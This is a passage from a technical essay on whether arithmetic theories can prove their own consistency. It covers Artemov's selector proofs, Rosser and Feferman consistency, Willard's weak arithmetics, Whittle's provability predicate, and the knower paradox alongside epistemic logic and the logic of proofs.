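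The theory PA_ω, which contains a consistency axiom for each earlier theory in its sequence, has a very short selector proof of its own consistency. Any derivation in PA_ω uses finitely many axioms, so it is already a derivation in some earlier theory. The consistency axiom for that theory implies that the derivation does not end in a contradiction.

PA has no such axioms, so Artemov uses partial truth definitions instead. Given a derivation D in PA, the selector does the following:

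1. Join all the lines of D into one long sentence, δ, and find an n for which Trₙ covers δ.
2. Write out a proof in PA of δ → Trₙ(⌜δ⌝).
3. Write out a proof of δ. This is easy, because D already contains a proof of each of its lines.
4. Combine these into a proof of Trₙ(⌜δ⌝), so that every line of D satisfies Trₙ.
5. Write out a proof of ¬Trₙ(⌜0 = S0⌝).
6. Conclude that 0 = S0 is not a line of D.

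Each step is a calculation, and PA can prove that the procedure always delivers what it should. So PA proves

∀x Prf(s(x), ⌜¬Prf(x, 9450)⌝)

For any particular number n, the agent can then derive ¬Prf(n, 9450), because PA proves Prf(m, ⌜φ⌝) → φ for each particular number m. If m codes a proof of φ, PA proves φ, and otherwise PA refutes Prf(m, ⌜φ⌝). Selector proofs therefore add no theorems to PA. They also don't yield Con(PA), which would require the same step for all numbers at once.

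### Whether this is consistency as Hilbert meant it

Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, concludes that PA proves its own consistency and that the opposite view rests on a mistake about what consistency is. Hilbert was concerned with actual derivations, which are finite and coded by ordinary numbers. PA cannot restrict its quantifiers to those numbers, since it has non-standard models, and in some of these an extra element appears to code a proof of 0 = S0. Artemov infers that Con(PA) excludes more than Hilbert asked for. The series of sentences ¬Prf(n, 9450), where 9450 is the code of 0 = S0, excludes only actual derivations. PA already proves every sentence in the series, whereas adding Con(PA) makes PA stronger. He accepts that Con(PA) is still the right tool for comparing the strength of theories.

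A selector that Artemov himself describes raises a problem for this claim. It uses a trick from the last section's derivation of implicit commitment. If x does not code a proof of 0 = S0 in PA, a calculation proves ¬Prf(x, 9450). If x does code such a proof, ¬Prf(x, 9450) follows from the contradiction. PA easily proves that this procedure always works, but it would work just as well if PA were inconsistent. Grobner proves that every theory with a modest amount of arithmetic has a selector of this kind.

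Artemov dismisses the simple selector because it gives a "fake proof" when a derivation does end in 0 = S0. Grobner tries to define a better selector, one that extracts the axioms a derivation actually uses, proves that those axioms are consistent, and only then infers that the derivation does not end in 0 = S0. He shows that every extension of PA in the language of arithmetic has such a selector, as does ZF.

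This is a real difference in reasoning, but the two selectors succeed for the same theories. Both succeed even for PA with 0 = S0 as an extra axiom. Given a derivation that uses this axiom, Grobner's selector has to prove that a set of axioms containing 0 = S0 is consistent, which it can do because the theory proves everything. Artemov's selector succeeds because at step 3 it takes its proof of δ from D itself. So the sentence that the agent proves about its selector fails the test, because it would be true even if the agent were inconsistent.

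Artemov answers that a consistency proof combines an informal mathematical argument, which fails if the theory is inconsistent, with a formalisation of that argument, which shows only that it used no axioms from outside the theory. He adds that defenders of Con(PA) also rely on an informal judgement when they choose it over contrived alternatives. They do, but only once, to settle what Con(PA) means, whereas Artemov needs such a judgement for each selector. He also grants that the value of the proof depends on how much one already trusts the theory.

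Heck (2019), in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, made a similar objection using □ in place of a selector. For every theory T that contains Robinson arithmetic, Robinson arithmetic with induction for Σ1 formulas proves that T proves each sentence "n does not code a contradiction in T". This holds even when T is the inconsistent theory PA + 0 = 1. Artemov objected that Heck had tested a notion Artemov himself rejected, since □ means only that some proof exists. Heck replied that Artemov's argument is just an informal proof of the same thing.

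### What selector proofs can reach

In *Properties of Selector Proofs*, Gadsby (2025) leaves the philosophical dispute aside and studies what selectors can do. The selector and □ versions are closer than Artemov's complaint suggests. If PA proves that, for every x, it has a proof of F(x), then a program that takes x and searches for the first proof of F(x) is a selector. This selector might not belong to the simple class of procedures that Artemov requires, but it is computable and PA can prove that it works.

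His most useful result concerns a property F(x) that one can check mechanically. PA has a selector proof for F if and only if PA proves

Con(PA) → ∀xF(x)

For the left-to-right direction, suppose PA proves every F(x) and is consistent. Then F(x) holds for every x, because a consistent PA has no false Π1 theorems. For the right-to-left direction, suppose the conditional holds, and take any x. If F(x) is true, PA proves it by calculation. If F(x) is false, the conditional implies that PA is inconsistent, so PA proves F(x) anyway. PA can carry out both arguments.

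Now let F(x) be "x does not code a proof of 0 = S0 in PA". The conditional becomes the tautology Con(PA) → Con(PA). PA has a selector proof of its own consistency exactly because it proves this tautology, so the agent learns no more about its consistency from the selector proof than from a tautology.

The same result holds for the consistency of other theories. PA has a selector proof that a theory W is consistent if and only if PA proves Con(PA) → Con(W). Gadsby credits this equivalence to Aleksandar Ignjatović. In 2019, Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently pointed out to Artemov that PA has no selector proof that PA + Con(PA) is consistent. By this equivalence, if PA had such a proof, it would prove that Con(PA) implies the consistency of PA + Con(PA), so PA + Con(PA) would prove its own consistency, contradicting Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Adding a second layer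 of selectors, which produce proofs that other selectors work, doesn't remove this limit.

Selectors do work for some theories stronger than PA. One such theory adds to PA "slow consistency", a weakened form of Con(PA) that covers larger and larger parts of PA only as far as a certain extremely fast-growing computation finishes. PA cannot prove this statement, but Anton Freund and Fedor Pakhomov used a selector to show in PA that adding it creates no contradiction if PA is consistent. The program from the last section that writes out a proof for each Goodstein sequence is also a selector.

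Gadsby's work also shows which selector proofs Gödel's theorem forbids. Artemov (2025), in *Non-Compact Proofs*, calls a selector proof compact if all the proofs its selector produces use axioms from one finite part of PA. For any given finite part, PA can prove that whatever that part proves is true, so a compact selector proof of F always yields an ordinary proof of ∀xF(x). By Gödel's theorem, a selector proof of consistency therefore can't be compact. Artemov's proof is not compact, because more complex derivations require more complex truth definitions, which require more induction axioms.

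### The case for Con(PA)

The orthodox reply to Artemov is that Con(PA) already means what Hilbert wanted. When we read Con(PA) as a statement about numbers, its variables range over the ordinary numbers, so it means that PA has no proof of 0 = S0. The extra elements in nonstandard models help explain why PA can't prove Con(PA), but they aren't part of its meaning. If they were, they would also be part of the meaning of "every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes", and no general sentence of arithmetic would mean what mathematicians take it to mean.

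One of Artemov's own arguments seems to support the orthodox side. Artemov (2025), in *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency*, sets out to show that PA proves its consistency equivalent to the series of sentences ¬Prf(n, 9450). To do this inside PA, he has to express "every sentence in the series is true" as a single sentence, which he does with Tr₁. He then proves this sentence equivalent to ∀x¬Prf(x, 9450), which is Con(PA). So an agent that can express the truth of the whole series in one sentence can't prove that sentence.

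Freund objected in 2019 that Hilbert wanted a consistency proof to show that the Π1 theorems of a theory are true, which Con(PA) guarantees and the series does not. Artemov (2019), in *Provability of Consistency*, accepted the mathematics but called this a later reconstruction of Hilbert's aims, since nobody had yet coded proofs as numbers in the 1920s. In the 2026 survey, however, Artemov claims that PA can certify its own Π1 theorems. His argument is that if PA proved a false Π1 sentence, some derivation k would end in a contradiction, and the selector rules out k. But the selector supplies only a proof in PA that k does not end in a contradiction, and PA would prove that even if k did, so only someone who already trusts PA's proofs can conclude that no such k exists.

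The survey also claims that selector proofs undercut Lucas's argument and remove a supposed logical barrier to self-verifying artificial intelligence. The first claim is doubtful, because Lucas relies on the truth of G, which follows from Con(PA) but not from the selector proof. On the second, an artificial reasoner could check each of its derivations with a selector, but it would get the same favourable result whether or not its axioms were consistent.

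### No contradiction within n symbols

Another weaker statement is still general but covers only proofs up to a given length. Let Con(T, n) be the sentence "no proof of a contradiction in T has n symbols or fewer". It partly passes the test, since it is false if T has a proof of a contradiction that short.

Each true sentence of this kind has an obvious proof in PA, which checks one by one that no string of up to n symbols is a proof of a contradiction. With an alphabet of 16 symbols, there are more than 10¹²⁰ strings of 100 symbols, so no agent could ever write down the proof for n = 100.

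In the 1980s the Czech logician Pavel Pudlák found much shorter proofs by using partial truth definitions. A proof with n symbols contains only sentences with at most n symbols, so a truth definition of limited size applies to all of them, and one argument covers every such proof. As Grobner reports, the resulting proofs of Con(PA, n) in PA are bounded in length by a polynomial in n, and the same holds for ZF. Pudlák and Harvey Friedman also showed that the length must grow at least as fast as some root of n, so no fixed length is enough for the agent to prove Con(PA, n) for every n.

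Pudlák conjectured that PA has no proofs of polynomial length for Con(T, n) when T is a considerably stronger theory. If he is right, an agent needs a much longer proof to show that a much stronger agent's proofs of a given length reach no contradiction than to show the same of its own, even though it can prove every such statement.

An agent that proves Con(T, n) in T relies on T's own axioms. If those axioms lead to a contradiction, the agent may have a proof of Con(T, n) even though Con(T, n) is false. The proof is therefore not enough to rule out a contradiction, even for an agent with limited time that will never write a proof longer than some bound.

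### Altered definitions of proof

One can also keep the form of Con(T) and change its definition of provability. In Grobner's deliberately silly example, a sentence is provable* if it has a proof and is not the sentence 0 = 1. PA immediately proves that 0 = 1 is not provable*. If PA is consistent, the provable* sentences are exactly its theorems, but nobody would accept this as a proof of consistency.

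Rosser's definition is less obviously a trick. A Rosser proof of φ is an ordinary proof of φ for which no smaller number codes a proof of ¬φ. If PA is consistent, every proof is a Rosser proof. PA proves that 0 = S0 has no Rosser proof:

1. PA proves 0 ≠ S0. Let k be the code of a proof of it.
2. A Rosser proof of 0 = S0 would have to have a code smaller than k, since otherwise the proof coded by k would disqualify it.
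3. PA checks the numbers below k one by one and finds that none of them codes a proof of 0 = S0.

Rosser consistency depends only on an initial stretch of numbers. As Heck points out, Robinson arithmetic proves the Rosser consistency of many inconsistent theories, because this requires only that a proof of 0 ≠ 1 come before the first proof of 0 = 1. U, the theory that proves its own inconsistency, also proves its own Rosser consistency.

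In 1960 Feferman altered the definition of an axiom instead. His definition lists the axioms of PA and counts an axiom only if the axioms up to and including it are consistent. If PA is consistent, every axiom counts, so the definition describes exactly PA. PA can prove that the axioms that count are consistent by considering two cases. If every initial part of the list is consistent, the whole list is too, because a proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many axioms. If some initial part is inconsistent, the axioms that count are those before the first one that makes the list inconsistent, so they are consistent.

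Mostowski's result gives Feferman's definition an advantage over Rosser's. PA proves Con(PA[k]) for each k, so it proves that each of its axioms counts as an axiom under Feferman's definition. Provability in Feferman's sense therefore satisfies D1. It also satisfies D2, so the agent can still chain its proofs together. By Gödel's argument, it must then fail D3. It fails because whether an axiom counts depends on the consistency of a list of axioms, which no mechanical check can determine. An agent that has a proof in Feferman's sense may therefore be unable to verify that it has one. Rosser's definition satisfies D1 but must fail D2 or D3, depending on the order in which one codes the proofs.

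Both definitions build in the consistency that the agent wanted to prove. *Proving Unprovability* (Whittle 2017) illustrates this with the system of Frege's *Grundgesetze*, in which Bertrand Russell found a contradiction. Even that system is consistent under such a definition of proof. The important question is still whether a system is consistent under the ordinary definition, and PA can't prove its own consistency in that sense. PA also can't prove that the altered definitions agree with the ordinary one, because Con(PA) would follow.

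### Arithmetics too weak for Gödel's argument

From 1993 the computer scientist Dan Willard developed theories that prove their own consistency without building it into the definition of proof. They include an axiom stating, roughly, that no proof from the axioms, including this one, ends in a contradiction. Adding such an axiom to PA makes it inconsistent, as the last section showed. Willard avoids this by using a weaker arithmetic.

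His languages replace addition and multiplication with operations such as subtraction and division, whose results are never larger than the numbers they start from. They can still express that z is the sum of x and y, as z ≥ x and z − x = y, so the theories can state and prove that 5 is the sum of 2 and 3. The theories can also include an axiom scheme that makes all of PA's Π1 theorems available in translation. But they lack some of the general claims that bigger numbers exist.

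How much Willard's theories must give up depends on the kind of proof their consistency statements cover. Those that prove their consistency for ordinary proofs, which use modus ponens, do not prove that every number has a successor. Robert Solovay, building on work by Pudlák, showed that a consistent theory with the usual laws for sums and products cannot prove its own consistency for ordinary proofs if it proves that every number has a successor. Other theories of Willard's prove that every two numbers have a sum, but not that every two numbers have a product. These prove their consistency only for semantic tableaux, a method of proof that searches systematically for a counterexample and does not use modus ponens. Willard showed that a wide range of theories with products cannot prove even their consistency for semantic tableaux.

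Multiplication matters because repeating it yields large numbers quickly. Doubling 2 ten times gives 2048, which has four digits, while squaring it ten times gives a number with 309 digits. A theory that proves every two numbers have a product can therefore give a short proof that there are numbers large enough to code very long proofs, and Gödel's argument needs such numbers.

Willard's consistency statements pass the test because they are false if the theory is inconsistent. But an agent that can't prove that every number has a successor can't prove that a program counting upwards will get past every number. An agent that can prove that any two numbers have a sum does better here, but its consistency statement covers only tableau proofs, which don't use modus ponens. Every proof with modus ponens has an equivalent tableau proof, but this may be enormously longer, and the agent's arithmetic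 is too weak to show that it always exists. So the agent can't conclude that its ordinary reasoning, which uses modus ponens, is consistent.

### A new word for "provable"

Whittle wants to keep all of arithmetic and the ordinary meaning of provability. He objects to remarks like the philosopher Haim Gaifman's that a computer that knows only what it can prove "cannot know that it is consistent". Gödel showed this for consistency statements that use number codes, but Whittle argues that an agent could have another way of talking about its own proofs.

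He starts from any theory T that we accept and adds a new predicate, Pr, which applies to sentences. He intends it to mean "provable in T⁺", where T⁺ is the extended theory itself. T⁺ has two new rules:

- from A, infer Pr(A);
- from ¬A, infer ¬Pr(A).

It also has an axiom saying that any logical consequence of finitely many provable sentences is provable. T⁺ can now prove its own consistency:

1. T⁺ proves 0 ≠ S0, so by the second rule it proves ¬Pr(0 = S0).
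2. If some sentence and its negation were both provable, then by the axiom 0 = S0 would be provable, since it follows from them.
3. So no sentence is provable together with its negation.

Whittle proves that, when Pr has its intended meaning, T⁺ has only true theorems if T does. Gödel's argument doesn't apply because T⁺ satisfies D1 and D2 for Pr but not D3. Every sentence of the form Pr(A) → Pr(Pr(A)) is true, but T⁺ does not prove all of them.

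Whittle thinks that we should count D3 as desirable but not compulsory for a provability predicate, though some logicians would say that a predicate that fails D3 does not express provability. Whittle compares provability with truth. Tarski showed that a language can't contain its own truth predicate if the predicate obeys all the laws we would like, but Saul Kripke and others have since constructed languages that contain their own truth predicates, which obey most of those laws. Nobody now takes Tarski's theorem to show that a reasonable language can't contain its own truth predicate.

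He also describes a theory that satisfies D1, D2 and D3 for Pr and still proves its own consistency. Its language can express so little about the structure of its own sentences that no sentence can state its own unprovability. Another theory can prove that such self-referential sentences are unprovable, but it gives up some classical logic. For example, if b and c are two names for the sentence ¬Pr(c), it proves ¬Pr(b) and b = c, but not ¬Pr(c).

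Whittle's consistency statement passes the test if we give Pr its intended meaning, but little in T⁺ requires Pr to have that meaning. Whittle admits that all the rules and axioms of T⁺ also hold if Pr means "true" in one of Kripke's senses, and he answers that no theory forces its intended interpretation on its symbols. That is a fair answer to the charge that Pr is a truth predicate, but it does not make the consistency statement more useful. Suppose that T contains PA, and that a program searches through the numbers for a proof of 0 = S0 in T⁺. Whether the program ever stops is a question of arithmetic. If T⁺ is consistent, it cannot prove that the program runs for ever, because that would amount to proving Con(T⁺). Since T⁺ does prove ¬Pr(0 = S0), it cannot also prove that ¬Pr(0 = S0) implies that the search will fail.

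The second rule also assumes the consistency that the agent sets out to prove, because the step from "0 = S0 is false" to "0 = S0 is not provable" is correct only if T⁺ is consistent. We can justify the rule from outside if we believe that T is sound, but an agent that adopts it has assumed its own consistency as a rule instead of an axiom.

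## Why provability does not obey the laws of knowledge

A consistent agent whose theory is PA cannot prove its own consistency, which means it cannot prove that it has no proof of 0 = S0. But an agent that understands the word "know" seems able to reason that whatever it knows is true and 0 = S0 is false, so it does not know that 0 = S0. If knowing a sentence were the same as having a proof of it, this reasoning would prove the agent's consistency. So either the agent cannot reason in this way about its own knowledge, or its knowledge is not provability.

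### Two lists of laws

The usual laws of knowledge make up a modal logic called S4, which the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka and others applied to knowledge in the 1960s. Kφ means "the agent knows that φ". S4 adds three axiom schemes and a rule called necessitation to classical logic. Necessitation lets us infer Kφ from any theorem φ, so the agent knows the laws themselves.

| Law | For knowledge | For provability in PA |
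|---|---|---|
| Closure: K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ) | axiom of S4 | PA proves it |
| Knowing that one knows: Kφ → KKφ | axiom of S4 | PA proves it |
| Necessitation: from φ, infer Kφ | rule of S4 | holds for every theorem of PA |
| Factivity: Kφ → φ | axiom of S4 | true, but PA proves it only if PA proves φ |
| Known factivity: K(Kφ → φ) | theorem of S4 | false unless PA proves φ |

Since PA is sound, all three axioms of S4 are true of provability in PA. The clash comes when we apply necessitation to factivity:

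1. □⊥ → ⊥ (factivity)
2. □(□⊥ → ⊥) (from 1, by necessitation)

Line 1 is equivalent to Con(PA), so line 2 means that PA proves its own consistency, which is false.

### Gödel's note of 1933

Gödel noticed this clash in a two-page note about intuitionism. Intuitionists, who follow the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, hold that a mathematical statement is true only if we have a proof of it. Arend Heyting had published axioms for their logic in 1930, and Gödel wanted to interpret it in classical terms. As Makarenko (2019) explains in *Intuitionistic Logic versus Classical Logic*, he added to classical logic a symbol B for "it is provable that", gave it the laws of S4, and translated intuitionistic formulas by putting B in front of their parts. The law "φ or not φ", which intuitionists reject, becomes

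Bφ ∨ B¬Bφ

where ∨ means "or". This means that either φ is provable or it is provable that φ is not provable, and S4 does not prove it in general. Gödel claimed that every theorem of Heyting's logic becomes a theorem of S4. He conjectured the converse, which J. C. C. McKinsey and Alfred Tarski proved in 1948.

Gödel added that B cannot mean "provable in a given formal system", because that would contradict his second incompleteness theorem. It has to mean something like "provable by any correct means". The theorem does not apply to this wider notion because it has no list of axioms from which to build a standard consistency sentence.

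*On Two Models of Provability* (Artemov, 2007) describes two problems that the note left open. The first was to find the general laws of formal provability, which already had an exact definition. The second was to define the kind of provability that S4's exact laws described. Solovay's theorem about GL solved the first problem in 1976, but the second remained open until the 1990s.

### The paradox of the knower

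One might try to add the wider notion to the agent's theory as a new predicate. Suppose that the language of T contains the language of arithmetic and a predicate K that applies to codes of sentences, so that K⌜φ⌝ means "the agent knows φ". K is not defined as provability, so the second incompleteness theorem does not directly apply to it. But in 1963 the logician Richard Montague showed that two assumptions are enough to make T inconsistent:

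- T proves K⌜φ⌝ → φ for every sentence φ.
- If T proves φ, then T proves K⌜φ⌝.

The diagonal lemma gives a sentence δ for which T proves δ ↔ ¬K⌜δ⌝, so δ means "the agent does not know this sentence".

1. T proves K⌜δ⌝ → δ. (factivity)
2. T proves K⌜δ⌝ → ¬K⌜δ⌝. (from 1 and the choice of δ)
3. T proves ¬K⌜δ⌝. (from 2)
4. T proves δ. (from 3 and the choice of δ)
5. T proves K⌜δ⌝. (from 4, by necessitation)

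Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other. Bolander gives the example of the sentence "Mr X does not know this sentence". Mr X's neighbour can work out that it is true and so know it, but if Mr X follows the same reasoning, he knows it too, which makes it false.

The argument needs very little arithmetic. *A Paradox Remains* (Petzolt, 2008) states Montague's theorem for Robinson arithmetic. *A Note on Fixed Points in Justification Logics* (2014) points out that Tarski's theorem is a special case, because a truth predicate would satisfy both assumptions.

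Necessitation is a strong assumption, because it means the agent knows everything that T proves. David Kaplan and Montague published an earlier version of the paradox in 1960 that does not use it. Gorbow (2023), in *A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes*, lists this version's assumptions as factivity, known factivity, and a form of closure, which says that if PA proves φ → ψ and the agent knows φ, then the agent knows ψ. Here PA's logic also covers sentences that contain K. Let κ be a sentence equivalent to K⌜¬κ⌝, so that κ means "the agent knows that this sentence is false". Let F be the instance of factivity K⌜¬κ⌝ → ¬κ.

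1. PA proves F → ¬κ. (If κ held, K⌜¬κ⌝ would hold, and by F so would ¬κ.)
2. T proves F. (factivity)
3. T proves ¬κ. (from 1 and 2)
4. T proves K⌜F⌝. (known factivity)
5. T proves K⌜¬κ⌝. (from 1 and 4, by closure)
6. T proves κ. (from 5 and the choice of κ)

So T becomes inconsistent even if the agent knows only one instance of factivity and can draw one simple conclusion from it. *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* (2023) observes that the paradox depends on the assumption that the knower knows that it is truthful.

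### Knowledge as an operator

The usual response is to treat K as an operator, a symbol like ¬ that forms a new sentence when put before an old one. Kφ then contains φ itself rather than the numeral for φ's code. The diagonal lemma applies only to formulas with a variable for numbers, so it no longer gives us δ or κ.

In 1985 Shapiro created epistemic arithmetic by adding such an operator, with the laws of S4, to PA. According to Horsten's *Models for the Logic of Possible Proofs* (2000), the operator stands for absolute provability, which does not depend on any particular formal system.

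Epistemic arithmetic is consistent if PA is. Erasing every K from a proof in epistemic arithmetic turns factivity into φ → φ and the other axioms for K into tautologies too, while each use of necessitation just repeats a line. The result is a proof in PA, so a contradiction in epistemic arithmetic would give a contradiction in PA.

Epistemic arithmetic proves K¬K(0 = S0), "I know that I do not know that 0 = S0", by the reasoning at the start of this section. But it does not prove Con(PA), because Con(PA) contains no K, and erasing K from a proof of it would give a proof of Con(PA) in PA. So the agent can know that its knowledge is free of contradiction and still be unable to prove that no number codes a contradiction in PA. In a similar setting, *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (2011) constructs a machine that knows its own factivity.

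The operator makes it harder to make general statements about knowledge. Bolander imagines a user who asks a robot to put a striped block on a dotted one, when the robot has no information about a striped block. A predicate lets the robot state that it knows nothing about such a block, whereas with an operator it has to go through the block's possible positions and deny that it knows each one. Nor can it use the operator to state that none of its beliefs contradict each other, or that Alice knows at least as much about skiing as it does. Halbach and Horsten (2021), in *Self-Referential Gettier Sentences*, add that "whatever is known is true" seems to have the same form as "whatever is green is coloured", but with the operator it becomes a scheme rather than a single sentence.

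Using an operator also prevents the paradox only if the language has no self-referential sentences. Parent (2016), in *A new modal liar*, derives a contradiction for necessity from a proposition q that means "q is not necessary". The argument works for knowledge too. Suppose the agent knows that q is true if and only if it does not know q. If q were false, the agent would know q, so q would be true. Therefore q is true and the agent does not know it. But an agent that knows factivity can repeat this reasoning and come to know q. Parent avoids the rule of necessitation, but his rules let him use factivity in every possible world, which has the same effect as assuming that the agent knows factivity.

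Grim likewise argues in *Operators in the Paradox of the Knower* that switching to operators is not enough to escape the paradox. In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) concludes that S4 cannot be the logic of human knowledge, because people can express sentences such as "If I know this sentence is true, then 1+1=2". Such sentences make Löb's proof work for K, so an agent that knows every instance of factivity knows every sentence.

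Horsten finds a further problem if "provable" means that some mathematician could have a proof. In one situation, she might prove that 2 and 4 are the only numbers she has proved to be even. In another, she might prove that 2, 4 and 6 are the only ones. Each sentence is provable in this sense, so by the laws of S4 their conjunction is provable too, even though it could never be true. The problem does not affect epistemic arithmetic, because its language cannot describe what someone has proved in a particular situation.

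### Levels of knowledge

Another way to avoid the paradox is to replace K with a series of predicates K₁, K₂, K₃, …. K₁ applies only to sentences of arithmetic, K₂ applies also to sentences that contain K₁, and each later predicate applies also to sentences that contain the earlier ones. The sentence "the agent does not know₁ this sentence" contains K₁, so K₁ does not apply to it. The sentence is therefore true, and the agent can know₂ that it is true.

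For example, let K₁ mean provability in PA, K₂ provability in PA with reflection principles for PA, and so on up the sequence of theories. Every level is factive, and at each level from K₂ upwards the agent knows that the level below is factive. But the agent has no single predicate for knowledge across all levels, so it cannot state that everything it knows is true.

Gorbow keeps a single predicate K for all sentences but replaces the factivity scheme K⌜φ⌝ → φ with one axiom, "every sentence that is known is true", which uses a separate truth predicate. His theory proves φ if and only if it proves that φ is true, but it doesn't prove the conditional "if φ is true, then φ" for every φ. Line 1 of Montague's derivation therefore becomes "if the agent knows δ, then δ is true", and line 2 no longer follows.

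Gorbow's theory keeps necessitation and closure, and he proves that it is consistent. But its truth predicate comes from a theory by Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard that is ω-inconsistent. Each finite part of that theory holds of the ordinary numbers under some interpretation of "true", but no single interpretation makes the whole theory hold.

### Factivity that the agent does not know

Alexander (2012), in *The Rule of Global Necessitation*, keeps factivity, the scheme K⌜φ⌝ → φ, but does not let the agent know it. He distinguishes axioms the agent trusts from axioms that are true but that the agent may not know. We may infer K⌜φ⌝ from φ only if every axiom used in the proof of φ is trusted. The agent trusts PA, closure and the law that it knows what it knows, but not factivity. The theory proves δ, but the proof uses factivity, so Montague's derivation stops at line 4 and the agent does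 not know δ.

To prove that this theory is consistent, Alexander interprets K as derivability from the trusted axioms and axioms stating that the agent knows them. On this interpretation, all these axioms are true of the ordinary numbers, so everything derivable from them is also true, as factivity requires. This repair therefore again treats knowledge as provability in a theory whose soundness is evident only from outside that theory. Alexander notes that GLS, the logic of the true laws of provability, has the same structure.

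*Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* points out that this repair rules out the usual possible-worlds models of knowledge, because they always satisfy necessitation. The philosophical problem seems more serious. Halbach and Horsten report that factivity is widely taken to be part of the concept of knowledge. If so, an agent that doesn't know that knowledge is factive hardly seems to have the concept.

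### Knowledge as provable truth

We can also build factivity into knowledge by defining Kφ as the sentence φ ∧ □φ, "φ is true and PA proves it". Then Kφ → φ is a tautology, and the other laws of S4 follow from D1, D2 and D3. PA also proves K(Kφ → φ) for every φ. This doesn't let PA prove Con(PA), because ¬K⊥ means that no contradiction is both true and provable, which is trivial. K is still an operator rather than a predicate, since by Tarski's theorem no single formula of arithmetic expresses "φ is true and provable" for all φ.

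Artemov reports that several logicians independently found the general laws of this K. They are the laws of S4 plus an axiom named after the Polish logician Andrzej Grzegorczyk:

K(K(φ → Kφ) → φ) → φ

The resulting logic, S4Grz, has a consequence that does not suit ordinary knowledge. For any φ, the agent can never know that it fails to know the conditional "if φ, then I know φ":

1. In PA, □⊥ implies □ψ for every sentence ψ, because an inconsistent theory proves everything.
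2. So PA proves □⊥ → K(φ → Kφ).
3. If PA proved ¬K(φ → Kφ), it would therefore prove ¬□⊥, which is Con(PA).

People often know that they do not know something. For example, an astronomer knows that she does not know "if the number of stars is even, then I know that it is even".

The definition also counts some beliefs that are true by luck as knowledge. In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier described people whose justified beliefs are true only by accident, and most philosophers agree that these people lack knowledge. If we define K in the same way for the consistent theory U, which is PA + ¬Con(PA), the agent counts as knowing that "either PA is inconsistent or every Goodstein sequence reaches 0". U proves this from its false axiom that PA is inconsistent, but it is true because every Goodstein sequence does reach 0. The proof needs an axiom beyond PA, because PA + Con(PA) does not prove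 Goodstein's theorem and so PA alone cannot prove the statement.

With Gödel's translation, S4Grz exactly interprets intuitionistic logic. Artemov thinks this has limited significance because the interpretation relies on a classical notion of truth that intuitionists do not accept.

### Proofs with names

Artemov traces the failure of factivity to the words "there is" in "there is a proof of φ". In a non-standard model, the number that supposedly codes the proof may be one of the model's extra elements. But for each particular number m, PA proves Prf(m, ⌜φ⌝) → φ, as we saw with selector proofs.

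In Artemov's logic of proofs, the formula t:φ means "t is a proof of φ". It has these axioms, in addition to classical logic:

- s:(φ → ψ) → (t:φ → (s·t):ψ). Applying s to t gives a proof of ψ.
- t:φ → φ.
- t:φ → !t:(t:φ). Checking t gives a proof that t proves φ.
- s:φ → (s + t):φ and t:φ → (s + t):φ. The combination s + t proves whatever either proof does.

Constants also name proofs of the axioms. If c is a constant for the axiom t:φ → φ, then c:(t:φ → φ) is a theorem, so factivity itself has a named proof. When φ is ⊥, this theorem means that c proves that t is not a proof of a contradiction.

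Artemov showed that a formula is a theorem of this logic exactly when PA proves it on every suitable reading. He also showed that every theorem of S4 becomes a theorem of the logic of proofs if we replace each K with a suitable name. For example, S4 proves KA ∨ KB → K(KA ∨ B), which becomes

x:A ∨ y:B → (a·!x + b·y):(x:A ∨ B)

Here a is a constant for a proof of x:A → (x:A ∨ B), and b is a constant for a proof of B → (x:A ∨ B). If x proves A, then !x proves x:A, so a·!x proves x:A ∨ B. If y proves B, then b·y proves the same formula. The sum a·!x + b·y proves it in either case, even if we don't know which holds.

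Artemov (2014), in *Explicit Provability and Constructive Semantics*, calls S4 the "forgetful projection" of the logic of proofs, meaning that S4 is what remains if we forget which proof is which. This gave Gödel's calculus the exact interpretation it had lacked since 1933. In a 1938 lecture in Vienna, Gödel had suggested using explicit proofs, but the lecture remained unpublished until 1995, by which time Artemov had worked out the logic independently.

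The logic of proofs gains factivity by giving up general statements about proofs. It cannot express that no proof of a contradiction exists, so it cannot state Gödel's second theorem. *On Logic of Formal Provability and Explicit Proofs* (Nogina, 2014) combines it with GL to get a logic with both □φ and t:φ. Its names for proofs also allow finer distinctions than we make when we talk about knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Justification Logic*, evidence for P need not be evidence for P ∧ P, because seeing that the two are equivalent takes some effort. Some theorems of S4 also require a constant c that names a proof of a sentence containing c.

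In *Montague's Paradox, Informal Provability, and Explicit Modal Logic*, Dean (2014) adds quantifiers over proofs and reconstructs Montague's paradox in the larger system. He argues that we should reject unrestricted necessitation because it relies on an invalid principle about how "there is a proof" interacts with particular proofs.

### Knowledge, justified belief, or neither

Halbach and Horsten also question necessitation, for a different reason. The usual defence of necessitation is that someone who proves a sentence can believe it because of the proof, and so have a justified true belief. This defence assumes that justified true belief is knowledge, which Gettier's examples refute. Halbach and Horsten suggest that δ is another such example. Anyone who follows lines 1 to 4 of Montague's derivation can have a justified true belief in δ, but by line 3 the agent does not know δ. This is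 harder to accept than Gettier's own examples, in which people reach the truth by luck, because the proof of δ relies only on factivity and elementary logic.

Provability does not obey all the laws of S4, but this is weak evidence that it is not knowledge. By Montague's theorem, no predicate of sentences can obey all those laws in a consistent theory with basic arithmetic. The false theorems of U are better evidence, since nobody can know something false. In a sound theory, however, every theorem is true, and proving something from axioms one knows is an excellent way to come to know it.

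Provability does not match justified belief either, even though justified beliefs, unlike knowledge, can be false. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, but nobody is justified in believing every sentence. People are also justified in believing that they lack justification for certain claims, such as the claim that the number of stars is even. A consistent T that satisfies D1, D2 and D3 has no counterpart to this kind of belief, because it does not prove ¬□φ for any φ.

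Replacing knowledge with belief does not remove the paradox either. *A theorem concerning syntactical treatments of nonidealized belief* (2001) reports that Richmond Thomason extended Montague's result to idealised belief in 1980. Löb's theorem, which led Smullyan's reasoner to believe in his rheumatism cure, shows why we should expect such results.

Provability is not the same as knowledge or justified belief, because it depends only on what follows from the axioms, not on the agent's reasons for accepting them. A proof that the agent has found can give it knowledge if it knows the axioms, or justified belief if it is only justified in believing them. If the agent has no good reason to accept the axioms, the proof gives it neither.

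## An agent that knows its own program or its own truthfulness, but not both

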